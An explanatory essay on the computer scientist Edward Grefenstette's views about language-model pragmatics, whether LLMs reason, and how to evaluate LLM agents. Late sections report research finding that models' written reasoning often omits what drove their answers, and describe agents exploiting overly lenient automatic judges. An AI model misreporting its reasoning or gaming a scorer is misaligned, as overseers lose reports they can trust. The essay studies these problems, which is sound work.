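# Edward Grefenstette on LLM reasoning, agents and AI hype

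## Who Grefenstette is and what he said about language models up to early 2023

Edward Grefenstette is a Franco-American computer scientist who works on language, machine reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He is a director of research at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and an honorary professor at University College London (UCL). For several years he has commented publicly on what language models can and cannot do, mostly in interviews and short social media posts.

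Grefenstette came to computing from philosophy. After a degree in physics and philosophy at Sheffield, he did graduate work in logic and the philosophy of language at St Andrews. In 2008 he moved to Oxford's computer science department, where he wrote his doctorate and later taught. In an interview with Analytics India Magazine soon after GPT-4 came out, he said the lack of jobs in philosophy was part of the reason for the switch. In 2014 he co-founded Dark Blue Labs to commercialise the language research he and his colleagues did at Oxford. Google bought the company within months, and he took his team into DeepMind, which Google had acquired half a year earlier. He stayed while DeepMind grew from 80 people to more than 1,000, then left to help build the London office of Facebook AI Research. After three years there, he joined Cohere, a start-up that sells language models to businesses, as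 head of machine learning. By September 2023 he was back at DeepMind and advertising jobs there on the social network Bluesky, for research on "increasingly autonomous agents".

When Grefenstette made his remarks in late 2022 and early 2023, he worked for Cohere, a company that needed language models to be useful. On 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he spent two hours answering questions on Reddit as egrefen. He wrote that he already believed in these models before he joined Cohere, and that this belief led him to leave reinforcement learning research he was happy doing.

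### How a language model comes about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, and can then answer questions, write code and issue commands. In pretraining, its first and largest training stage, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in passages from a vast collection of text. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. A very large number of these adjustments produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful, and may continue a question with more questions.

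Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model to give answers that people like.

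### Meaning from context

Grefenstette's doctoral work belongs to distributional semantics, which models a word's meaning from the contexts in which the word occurs. Suppose someone counts how often three words turn up near "feed", "fur" and "drive". With invented counts, "cat" might get 8, 6 and 0, "dog" 9, 5 and 1, and "car" 1, 0 and 10. Each set of counts is a vector, an arrow in a space of three dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the words are. Here it runs from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions). For "cat" and "dog" it is

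(8×9 + 6×5 + 0×1) / (√100 × √107) ≈ 0.99

and for "cat" and "car" it is 8 / (√100 × √101), or about 0.08. Nobody has told the program what an animal is, yet it puts the two animals together and the car somewhere else.

Sentences are harder, because adding up the vectors for the words gives the same total for "dog bites man" as for "man bites dog". *Lessons from Ed Grefenstette*, a third-party digest of his papers and interviews, describes one remedy from his early work, which represents a verb as a matrix (a grid of numbers) that combines with the vectors of the nouns around it. If the matrix for "bites" holds 0.9 where a dog is the subject and a man the object, and 0.1 where the roles are reversed, word order affects the result. Grefenstette and his colleagues found that their approach resembled a rudimentary neural network, according to Analytics India Magazine, and this is roughly how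 he moved from the philosophy of language into deep learning.

An LLM learns from the same kind of evidence as a table of neighbour counts, namely which words occur with which, though it does not keep such a table. So the old question about distributional semantics, how much of meaning that evidence contains, also applies to LLMs. Optimists think it contains a great deal. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025), an interview with the Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield about his book on the subject, include the strong claim that one can learn what a cat is from words alone. Doubters point to things that text leaves out, such as grounding (the link between a word and the thing it stands for) and pragmatics (the way context and purpose shape what a speaker gets across).

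Grefenstette was mainly interested in pragmatics (what people do with words). In the Reddit answers, he named Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work as a strong influence, especially the idea that semantics (what words mean) cannot be fully separated from pragmatics. On that view, a system that handled word meanings but not their use in conversation would still lack part of the meaning. He had just co-written a paper that tried to measure how well systems handle that use.

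### The implicature paper

An implicature is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. For example, if Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday and he replies that he has to work, people will understand that he is declining, even though he hasn't mentioned the party.

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models understand him too. Grefenstette was the last of the six authors. The paper first appeared in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT, under the blunter title *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* ("zero-shot" means without worked examples in the prompt). The figures here come from the retitled version, which added ChatGPT and GPT-4 and appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2023.

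The test compares two texts. One reports Esther's question and Juan's reply and ends "which means no". The other is identical except that it ends "which means yes". A model passes the item if it assigns the first text a higher probability. This is lenient, since "no" only has to be more probable than "yes", not the most probable continuation. OpenAI did not expose probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers asked those models for a yes or no instead. They used 600 exchanges from an existing collection of English dialogue, put each into six differently worded templates, and ran everything both zero-shot and with solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%, and twenty human annotators, five to each item, averaged 86.2%.

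| Further training after pretraining | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| None (base model) | Cohere, 52 billion | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| On dialogue | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command, 52 billion | 60.2% | 75.4% |
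| A new instruction for each example | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

With no solved examples in the prompt, models that had only pretraining scored much closer to chance than to people. With five examples, the best of them, GPT-3, got about halfway from chance to the human average. Training on conversations did almost nothing for BlenderBot, admittedly a small model, though one might have expected it to help most. The models that scored well had instruction tuning in which every example carries its own instruction. The two Cohere rows are the clearest evidence for this, because Cohere-command is the Cohere base model plus that one kind of training. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker, because OpenAI had not published its exact methods and the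 models surely differed in other ways. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this, and base their conclusion on instruction tuning being the most obvious thing the successful models shared.

Cohere-command was an apparent exception because it scored poorly zero-shot, but a single example in the prompt raised its score to 72.8%. The score did not fall when the team reran the experiment with random labels on the examples. So the model could probably already resolve the implicature, and the examples were showing it what format to answer in.

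The hardest items for models were mostly also the hardest for people. If someone asks whether you know all these people and you say "Some", the answer means "not all" in almost any setting. If someone offers you a nightcap and you say you have to get up early, the listener needs to know something about alcohol and mornings to understand that you're declining. GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from items like the "Some" example, and the two scored about the same on items like the nightcap one.

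GPT-4 closed the gap with the average person, scoring 86.5%, when the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. In one item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 had failed this item under all six templates, but with written reasoning it answered correctly under five.

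So the claim in the original title soon stopped being true of the best models, at least on yes/no questions. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) takes it as known in its introduction that some leading models come close to human performance on selected implicature tests, while smaller or open models often still read literally. Its experiments also found that larger models agreed more closely with human interpretations, and that people rated answers as more relevant when the prompt had told the model to attend to what the user was implying. Yes/no items are also the easier cases of implicature. Ruis and colleagues give an example of a kind their test could not score, in which someone asks to borrow a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office". The reply conveys that the answer is yes, that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked.

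### His own answers in December 2022

Grefenstette brought up the paper on Reddit when someone asked what stood in the way of general AI. He wrote that even the most human-like models showed significant gaps on the simplest form of pragmatics the team could study at scale. He said he strongly believed in having humans in the loop during training, and that society should also have learning agents in the loop as it goes about its affairs, so that the agents learn how people communicate, cooperate and fight.

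The paper supports only part of this. It shows that training on a certain kind of human-written data goes with much better scores, but not that human involvement is necessary. One of its calculations is mild evidence that it isn't. If GPT-3's improvement with size continued in a straight line, a base model of about 642 billion parameters would match people with no instruction tuning at all (compared with 125 billion for Cohere-command). That is a long extrapolation from few points and shouldn't be given much weight. Still, the belief about humans in the loop seems to come more from Wittgenstein than from the data.

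Another questioner asked where he stood between people who call LLMs mere parrots and people who think them conscious. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and stands for the view that a language model stitches together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Grefenstette did not accept that a system's basic mechanism rules out emergent capabilities. He compared that argument to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and to "Leibniz's gap", after Leibniz's remark that a visitor walking around inside a thinking machine would find only parts pushing one another. In each case, he thought, the simplicity of the parts is weaker evidence against the abilities of the whole than it appears. He called the sceptics "intellectually misled" on this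 topic but praised their other research.

Even if "it only predicts the next word" doesn't prove that a model understands nothing, showing that the model understands something takes evidence about what it does, of the kind the implicature test collects. Searle's point with the Chinese room was that manipulating symbols by their shape cannot by itself supply their meaning, however complicated the manipulation gets. A defender of Searle would say this argument never depended on the parts being simple, and Grefenstette's short reply doesn't address it.

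He was more playful about consciousness. "I don't believe they are conscious because I don't believe we are," he wrote, siding with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that if "consciousness" is a linguistic fiction that points to how a system interacts with the world, then everything that interacts falls somewhere on a scale of complexity, and an LLM may be "a little bit conscious" in the sense that his keyboard is. Asked later in the session whether a sentient AI already existed, he said the answer was either "No" or "Yes, but trivially so", depending on which half of this view one took. He thought the discussion could help people decide when, if ever, to treat machines as individuals capable of suffering, but he did not explain how such a scale would help with that decision.

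Grefenstette called ChatGPT "amazing" but said it would not replace Google Search in its current form because, as far as he knew, it retrieved nothing from outside its training data. He was optimistic that models that search while they answer would partly fix hallucination (fluent statements that are false). A few months later, he told Analytics India Magazine that the risk of hallucination was "intrinsic", explaining that training rewards statements that are plausible given the data. He said such statements are true often enough that users come to expect truth.

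He also defended linguists against an old joke in the field that speech recognisers improve whenever a linguist gets fired. He argued that someone has to work out whether a model's errors follow a pattern, and whether a model built for one language community will serve another.

### The two interviews of early 2023

He gave two long podcast interviews within the next three months. The public record of both is mainly timed outlines, which show what he discussed and for how long, but not his answers.

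The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released *Prof. Edward Grefenstette*, an episode of about an hour, on 11 February 2023. It starts with semantics and concepts, turns to pragmatics after 14 minutes, and then spends nearly ten minutes on RLHF, more than on any other subject. Later segments cover retrieval, intelligence and agency, creativity, common sense, and the difference between thinking and knowing. The implicature paper is first on the reading list.

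*Lessons from Ed Grefenstette* paraphrases some of his answers from this interview. It reports him saying that models can reproduce the varied ways people use language, but that questions about intent and genuinely new concepts remain open. It also reports that he advised developers to try high-quality supervised examples before RLHF, whose feedback can be noisy and expensive, and warned that a model of human preferences is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. All of this is consistent with what he wrote on Reddit, but a paraphrase is poor evidence for any claim that depends on his exact words.

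The Gradient Podcast's *Ed Grefenstette*, dated 2 March, covers his doctoral research, the later Wittgenstein, and then whether LLMs can understand communication or only "bare language". The next segments are about whether language models capture something about pragmatics, what might serve as a proxy for grounding, and the essential difference that human-in-the-loop training makes. His reply to the stochastic parrots argument and his thoughts on consciousness together take about four minutes near the end.

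### The record after 2023

From the autumn of 2023 he worked at a large company again, and his public remarks got shorter. Most of them are posts on X and Bluesky, which he labels as personal, including his November 2024 posts on how models learn to reason and what agents are. Many are jokes or half-jokes. On his first day of regular posting on Bluesky, in November 2024, he asked whether to keep the site for "balanced takes" on machine learning and leave the spicy ones, mainly about politics, for Twitter. He opened his 17-part review of 2024 by asking readers to pardon his "usual self-indulgence". Some of the posts survive only as copies on other sites, often without the surrounding conversation, so it can be hard to tell how seriously he meant them. The posts also leave out most of his research. At the end of 2025 he said he could not share most of that year's work.

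## Whether language models reason

On 17 August 2024 Grefenstette joked on X that books are "OBVIOUSLY capable of reasoning", since anyone can "literally watch them reason IN PLAIN ENGLISH". According to SuperX, a site that profiles X accounts, he was quoting a post from earlier that day by AISafetyMemes, an account about the dangers of AI. Judging by the parody, AISafetyMemes had claimed that language models obviously reason because people can watch them do it.

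Someone who says that a model reasons may mean that it prints text that looks like reasoning, that it solves problems that take reasoning, or that the process inside it is itself reasoning. These can come apart. A geometry textbook is full of reasoning on the page and solves nothing, while a pocket calculator solves sums without showing any steps. The argument that Grefenstette was mocking goes from the printed text straight to the process:

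1. A language model prints steps that read like reasoning.
2. Anything that visibly sets out such steps is reasoning.
3. So the model is reasoning.

Replacing "language model" with "book" in the joke keeps the first line true but makes the conclusion absurd, so the second line must be false.

The comparison with books doesn't show that models cannot reason, because a defender can revise the argument's second line to say that a system reasons if it produces correct steps for problems that are new to it. Books are not a counterexample to this version, because their text is fixed. A textbook that works out (7 − 4) × 7 won't contain the steps for (9 − 2) × 5 unless its author worked that out too, whereas a model will write out steps for either. But it is hard to know which problems are new to a model. If its training text already contained both sums, it might be doing something closer to looking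 up the steps in a book.

A day later Andriy Burkov, who writes machine learning textbooks, took the opposite view, posting that anyone who had worked with LLMs would know they are "obviously pattern-matching machines". The blog Thought Eddies (2024) replied that it was unclear where pattern matching stops and reasoning starts, since its author also picked up skills by watching how more skilled people solve problems. "Pattern matching" can mean recalling a stored answer, or recognising a kind of problem and applying a method that fits. Grefenstette had helped to run an experiment that tried to tell these two apart.

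### From whether to how

On 20 November 2024 Grefenstette introduced the experiment on Bluesky. He wrote that, whatever people think about "LLMs can/can't reason", the models "clearly can solve some reasoning problems", and he asked how they learn to do it and whether their dependence on the training data can be measured. He took no position on whether the process inside them counts as reasoning. This is compatible with the books post, which rejected a bad argument and left its conclusion open. He also reposted a colleague's remark that the evidence had contradicted the team's initial hypothesis.

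*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) is by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues. Laura Ruis had also led the implicature paper, and Grefenstette was the ninth of ten authors. Researchers normally check whether a system generalises by testing it on examples kept out of its training data. But with trillions of tokens of training text, nobody can be sure that a test question was kept out, and even reworded copies of benchmark questions in that text can raise a model's score. So the team instead looked for the training documents that had made the model's answers more likely.

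They used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from that data, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model got 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and answered half of them correctly. It also got 40 reasoning questions, on tasks where it was right at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations.

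### One sum, two explanations

The 7-billion-parameter model answered (7 − 4) × 7 by writing that 7 − 4 = 3, that 3 × 7 = 21, and that the answer is therefore 21.

If the model was retrieving the answer, the documents that most increased the likelihood of those lines should contain "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21", either together or separately. The same documents should have little effect on (9 − 2) × 5, which needs the lines 9 − 2 = 7 and 7 × 5 = 35.

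If the model had learned a procedure, such as working out the bracket and then multiplying, a document that works through (12 − 6) × 8 should help with both questions by a similar amount, even though it contains neither answer. The paper calls this procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task rather than knowledge of a particular fact.

The two explanations therefore predict different things about which documents matter, and about whether the same ones matter for different sums.

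### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the outcome from the trained model alone, by calculating how the parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a given answer:

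influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x, and f is the log probability it gives to the answer. Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the overall training loss curves, and so how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

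For example, in a made-up model with a single parameter, raising the parameter improves the prediction of the document (∇L = −2) and makes the answer more likely (∇f = 3), and H is 4. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so the document makes the answer more likely. If raising the parameter had made the document harder to predict (∇L = +2), the influence would be −1.5, and the document would make the answer less likely.

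For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. The team approximated it from 100,000 documents, treating the layers as independent. They counted only the feed-forward parts, which leaves out attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. Scoring the whole pretraining set for a single question would still take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. They divided each score by the amount of information in the answer so that they could compare long and short answers.

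Because the scores rely on so many approximations, Ruis and colleagues checked whether they were meaningful on smaller jobs where retraining was feasible. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on Wikipedia text, then removed the 300 passages with the highest scores and fine-tuned it again. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 23.05, compared with 22.15 when they removed 300 passages at random. In a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the high-scoring documents also reduced the accuracy of its answers more than random removal did.

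### What the influential documents contained

For each question, the team searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The factual rate probably fell because the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The team counted a reasoning answer as found even when its steps were scattered over separate documents, which favored the retrieval explanation. Both reasoning answers found for the smaller model were scattered in this way.

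A search of part of the sample found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and a full answer for one, in documents outside the top 500. Text like "7 − 4 = 3" was therefore in the sample but had little influence on what the model wrote. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because missing answers would mean little if the sample had never contained them.

The other prediction also held up fairly well. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, and the same was true in three of the four pairings of model and task. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. Part of the overlap came from the way documents lay out their steps, though it was mostly absent from control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Individual documents also mattered less, on average, for reasoning than for facts, especially in the larger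 model.

For the slope questions, the team found documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Code mattered across all the tasks. Documents from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code sources about twice as often. Code was similarly over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. The study therefore shows that code has a large effect on mathematical reasoning, but not that more code is always better.

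In the larger model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, although a general skill might be expected to depend on its sources more evenly. The authors suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the result could also be noise.

### How far the study goes

The main weakness is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed rare documents from which the models retrieve their answers. Ruis and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant, the overlap between questions was strong, and the control questions gave different results. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their argument seems right for the arithmetic but somewhat weaker for the linear equations.

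They also left out the fine-tuning data and tested only mathematical tasks that the models already did well. They call their results evidence and not proof, and they do not deny that models sometimes recite contaminated data or that their reasoning can be brittle. They claim that models can, in principle, reason by combining procedures from related documents.

This does not establish that the process inside a model is reasoning. The influence scores concern the probability of the text the model wrote, including its written steps. They show where the ability to write those steps came from, but are little evidence of what the network computes as it writes them. A sceptic could also point out that a calculator applies a procedure to new numbers and nobody says that it reasons. The best reply is probably that someone built the procedure into the calculator, while the model learned it from examples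 and has to recognise when it applies. Whether that is enough depends on how one defines "reasoning", which a ranking of documents cannot settle.

Later work tested a related idea by changing the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which different kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improved different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training models on such abstract data improved their later pretraining on language, code and mathematics, at several model sizes.

  

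In both papers, "procedural" data is data generated by a program, not text such as a web page explaining how to find a slope. The papers support the broader idea that exposure to procedures builds reasoning ability, but they don't replicate the 2024 result.

### Constructive scepticism

On 9 December 2024, Grefenstette advised researchers to be "constructively skeptical about LLMs". He said they should look for failures by building with the models, and then "find out if the failure is systemic or just transient". He argued that this would leave them well placed either to build what comes next or to benefit if the models keep improving.

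The advice is sensible, but the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart at the time. The failure named in the implicature paper's original title proved transient within months. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that models trained to write out long reasoning failed completely on sufficiently large puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, took this as one more sign that they generalise poorly. The programmer Simon Willison thought it mattered more whether the models were useful once people understood their limits, and he noted that reasoning models were solving many problems that earlier LLMs could not.

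Mathematics has since given much stronger evidence that models can solve problems that take reasoning. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are shortcuts for calculating large determinants, but the proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, there is no comparable shortcut for permanents, because the number of additions and multiplications they need grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

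The question was still open, so the models cannot have retrieved a finished proof. They may well have combined methods from other proofs, which would fit the procedural account, but an experiment on school mathematics with two models from 2024 can't establish that. Whether they did hardly matters for the repaired version of the argument about books, because the models produced correct steps for a problem that nobody had solved.

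As Aaronson noted, both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every inference, so readers don't have to trust the models on those steps. Without such a check, caution still makes sense, because a model that can find a correct proof can also write plausible arguments that are wrong. In *Metis Reasoning*, Constantin (October 2026) quoted a co-founder of that London start-up as saying that the arguments models come up with "basically can't be trusted".

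The steps a model writes out may not reflect what it actually computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that it ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. The model did calculate the answer, but when the researchers asked how, it wrongly described carrying the one, as schools teach.

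Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning on hard problems made the written reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. By Grefenstette's test, this unfaithfulness looks more systemic than transient, at least for the kind of training they tried.

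## What LLM agents are and how to tell whether they work

On 19 November 2024, the day before he introduced the reasoning study, Grefenstette posted an eleven-part thread on Bluesky about LLM agents. He thought agents had become fashionable because people had realised that a model's output can serve as a "DSL which directs side effects in the world". A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small programming language for one kind of job. He then complained about how the field talked about agents and raised four questions he considered open.

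### Text as commands

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for a flight to Edinburgh on Friday. On its own, the chatbot can only write about flights. Without changing the model, a developer can tell it to write lines such as `search("London", "Edinburgh", "Friday")` and `book("flight 12")`, and attach a program that runs each line and pastes the result back into the model's input. Each line is a tool call, and these calls let the model book the flight with the traveller's money.

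The definition is so broad that a chatbot that calls a calculator once would nearly qualify, though few people would call it an agent. The word usually also implies several steps, with the result of one affecting the next. AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, a blog post about agent benchmarks, uses this fuller sense, describing agents as LLMs that work with other software, such as web search and code terminals, on jobs like finding and fixing bugs.

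Grefenstette also argued that the idea of agents predates their popularity, and that Google's 2022 report on its dialogue model LaMDA had already pointed to them. Google had trained LaMDA to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator before it replied. These queries are a command language of the kind he described, although LaMDA's tools only returned information and could not book anything.

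### The same problem in older terms

Grefenstette complained that people working on LLM agents were renaming ideas that reinforcement learning already had. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that has to act when it can observe only part of the state of its environment. The travel assistant fits this model easily. The right-hand column lists common terms from LLM engineering as an illustration; the list is not Grefenstette's own.

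| Part of a POMDP | For the travel assistant | Newer name |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which seats are left, and what the traveller really needs | Environment |
| Observation | Search results and the traveller's messages | Context |
| Action | Search, ask a question, book, cancel | Tool call or reply |
| Reward | How well the trip suits the traveller, minus the trouble it took | Evaluation score |
| Policy | The rule for choosing the next action | Model, prompt and surrounding code |

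A POMDP also specifies how each action changes the state and how likely each observation is in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This gives a precise way to decide when an assistant should stop and ask, which developers often settle by trial and error. Suppose the cheapest Friday flight leaves in the evening, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that any time will do. Booking it is worth 10 if that is right and −20 if the traveller had a meeting at noon, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking annoys the traveller, which subtracts 1, but it leads to the right flight, for a total of 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 99% sure, booking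 straight away would be worth 9.7, so it should book without asking.

So the complaint seems fair to the mathematics, but it is less fair to the engineering. Reinforcement learning agents traditionally started with no knowledge, whereas an LLM has been trained on a lot of text about airports before it books a flight. The older theory also assumes that the reward is given. The rules of chess define one, but nobody has written down the reward for a good trip, and the numbers above are invented.

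Six days after the thread, Grefenstette asked researchers who work on multi-agent systems whether any variant of these models covered the case where exactly one agent acts on the environment at each step and the agents decide among themselves which one. A flight-booking agent and a hotel-booking agent that share one credit card would be an example.

### Which uses matter, and what counts as success

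The first of his four questions was which uses of agents matter. Someone who flies twice a year may save little time with a travel assistant, since they still have to check what it booked. A company that books 200 trips a week under a written travel policy could save a lot, and the policy already defines much of what makes a booking good. Grefenstette predicted that many agent start-ups would fail because they had no defined use. This is more useful as advice than as a forecast, because most start-ups fail and he gave no number or date to test the prediction against.

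Once the use is clear, someone has to decide how to measure success, and Grefenstette thought that measures for complex agents were lacking. This was a reasonable view at the time, even though many benchmarks existed. *AI agents that matter* (2025), which first circulated a few months before the thread, counted more than a dozen for agents, but argued that researchers had no standard way of running them, so results were often impossible to reproduce.

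Part of the difficulty is deciding what to inspect. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, separates four possibilities, which for the travel assistant might look like this:

- the answer, such as whether the fare it quotes is correct
- the artifact, such as the itinerary it writes
- the state of the environment, such as whether the airline's database holds a booking in the right name
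- the whole workflow, including whether the hotel dates match the flights and whether the traveller approved the payment

According to the survey, a correct answer does not show that the steps behind it were correct. For example, an assistant could reserve and cancel three seats before quoting the right fare.

An average score also doesn't show how predictable an agent is. If two assistants each succeed on 80% of trips, one might fail on every foreign flight and no domestic ones, while the other fails at random. A traveller can work around the first assistant's failures but can't tell when to check the second. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard describes a proposal by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, among others, to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

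### Whether a cheap judge can stay close to a human one

People can judge a few hundred trips, but training an agent may take millions of attempts. Grefenstette therefore asked whether automatic evaluation, in which a program or another model scores the attempts, could be inexpensive and still consistent with human judgement.

A program could pass any trip that has a confirmed booking and costs less than the budget. People would agree with most of its verdicts until the assistant started booking 5 a.m. flights with two changes, which also pass. Even close agreement on ordinary trips guarantees little about the trips the assistant will choose. Suppose the program matches human judgement on 95 trips out of 100, and the assistant drafts 50 itineraries and submits the one with the highest score. Itineraries that the program scores too highly are then especially likely to be chosen, because the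 assistant is selecting for high scores.

A model should be a better judge than a simple program because it can take into account preferences such as not wanting to change planes twice on the way to Edinburgh. Willison noted that when Anthropic built its research agents, the team found that a model worked well as a judge but human evaluation was also essential.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined whether coding assistants such as Claude Code could design the evaluations themselves, using 20 agents from 14 fields. It attributes their failures to a mismatch between general coding and the specialised reasoning needed to design an evaluation. There was no answer key for a good evaluation, so the study compared evaluations in pairs on qualities such as the relevance of their metrics. Someone or something has to judge those comparisons, which raises Grefenstette's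 question again. The paper appeared a year and a half after his thread and still calls evaluation "the bottleneck in agent deployment".

### Practice that resembles real use

His last question was whether developers can generate training data that resembles real use. He had already approached this question in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which argued that AI research was moving from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from", because methods for training large models had advanced further than methods for finding useful training data.

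Self-play is the best-known way to generate practice. A chess program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, and the rules determine who won. For the travel assistant, a second model could play the traveller. But no rules determine whether the trip was good, and the model may imitate a traveller poorly. A paper that Natasha Jaques presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 found that models playing people often drift out of character and contradict what they said earlier, according to an account of the conference by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners.

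Grefenstette spoke at the same conference. According to Amplify Partners, he suggested that LLMs combined with unsupervised environment design might be enough to make self-play and automatic task creation work throughout training. In unsupervised environment design, a program creates the tasks and tries to match them to what the agent has yet to learn. Suppose a designer can choose between three mazes:

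| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that only wanted the agent to do badly would pick the maze with no exit, and the agent would learn nothing there. A designer that looks for the largest gap picks the winding one, where the agent has the most room to improve. The gap is known as regret, and the two sides play a min-max game over it:

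min over π, max over θ, of [best score in θ − score of π in θ]

The designer chooses the environment θ to maximize the gap, and the agent adjusts its policy π to minimize it. If practice raises the agent's score in the winding maze from 0.2 to 0.75, the gap there falls to 0.05. The nearly straight maze, with a gap of 0.1, is then the designer's best choice until the designer invents something harder. Grefenstette liked such games, and the day before his thread he had named better min-max objectives as the route to AGI.

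In practice nobody knows the best possible score. Michael Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, used a second agent's score in its place. The designer looks for environments where the second agent does much better than the first, which proves that the task is possible. In their experiments the method produced increasingly complex environments, and the agents it trained did better in unfamiliar ones. But if a maze has an exit that neither agent can find, the gap between their scores is zero and the designer ignores the maze.

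For the travel assistant, a request to get from London to Tokyo in two hours is impossible, like a maze with no exit, and a good designer would leave it out. But the formula doesn't favour requests that people actually make. The largest gap might come from a request for a trip with fourteen stopovers, each on a different airline. The method finds tasks that an agent can learn from, but Grefenstette also asked for tasks that are plausible. An LLM that has read many real requests might be able to propose these, which may be why he wanted to combine LLMs with this method.

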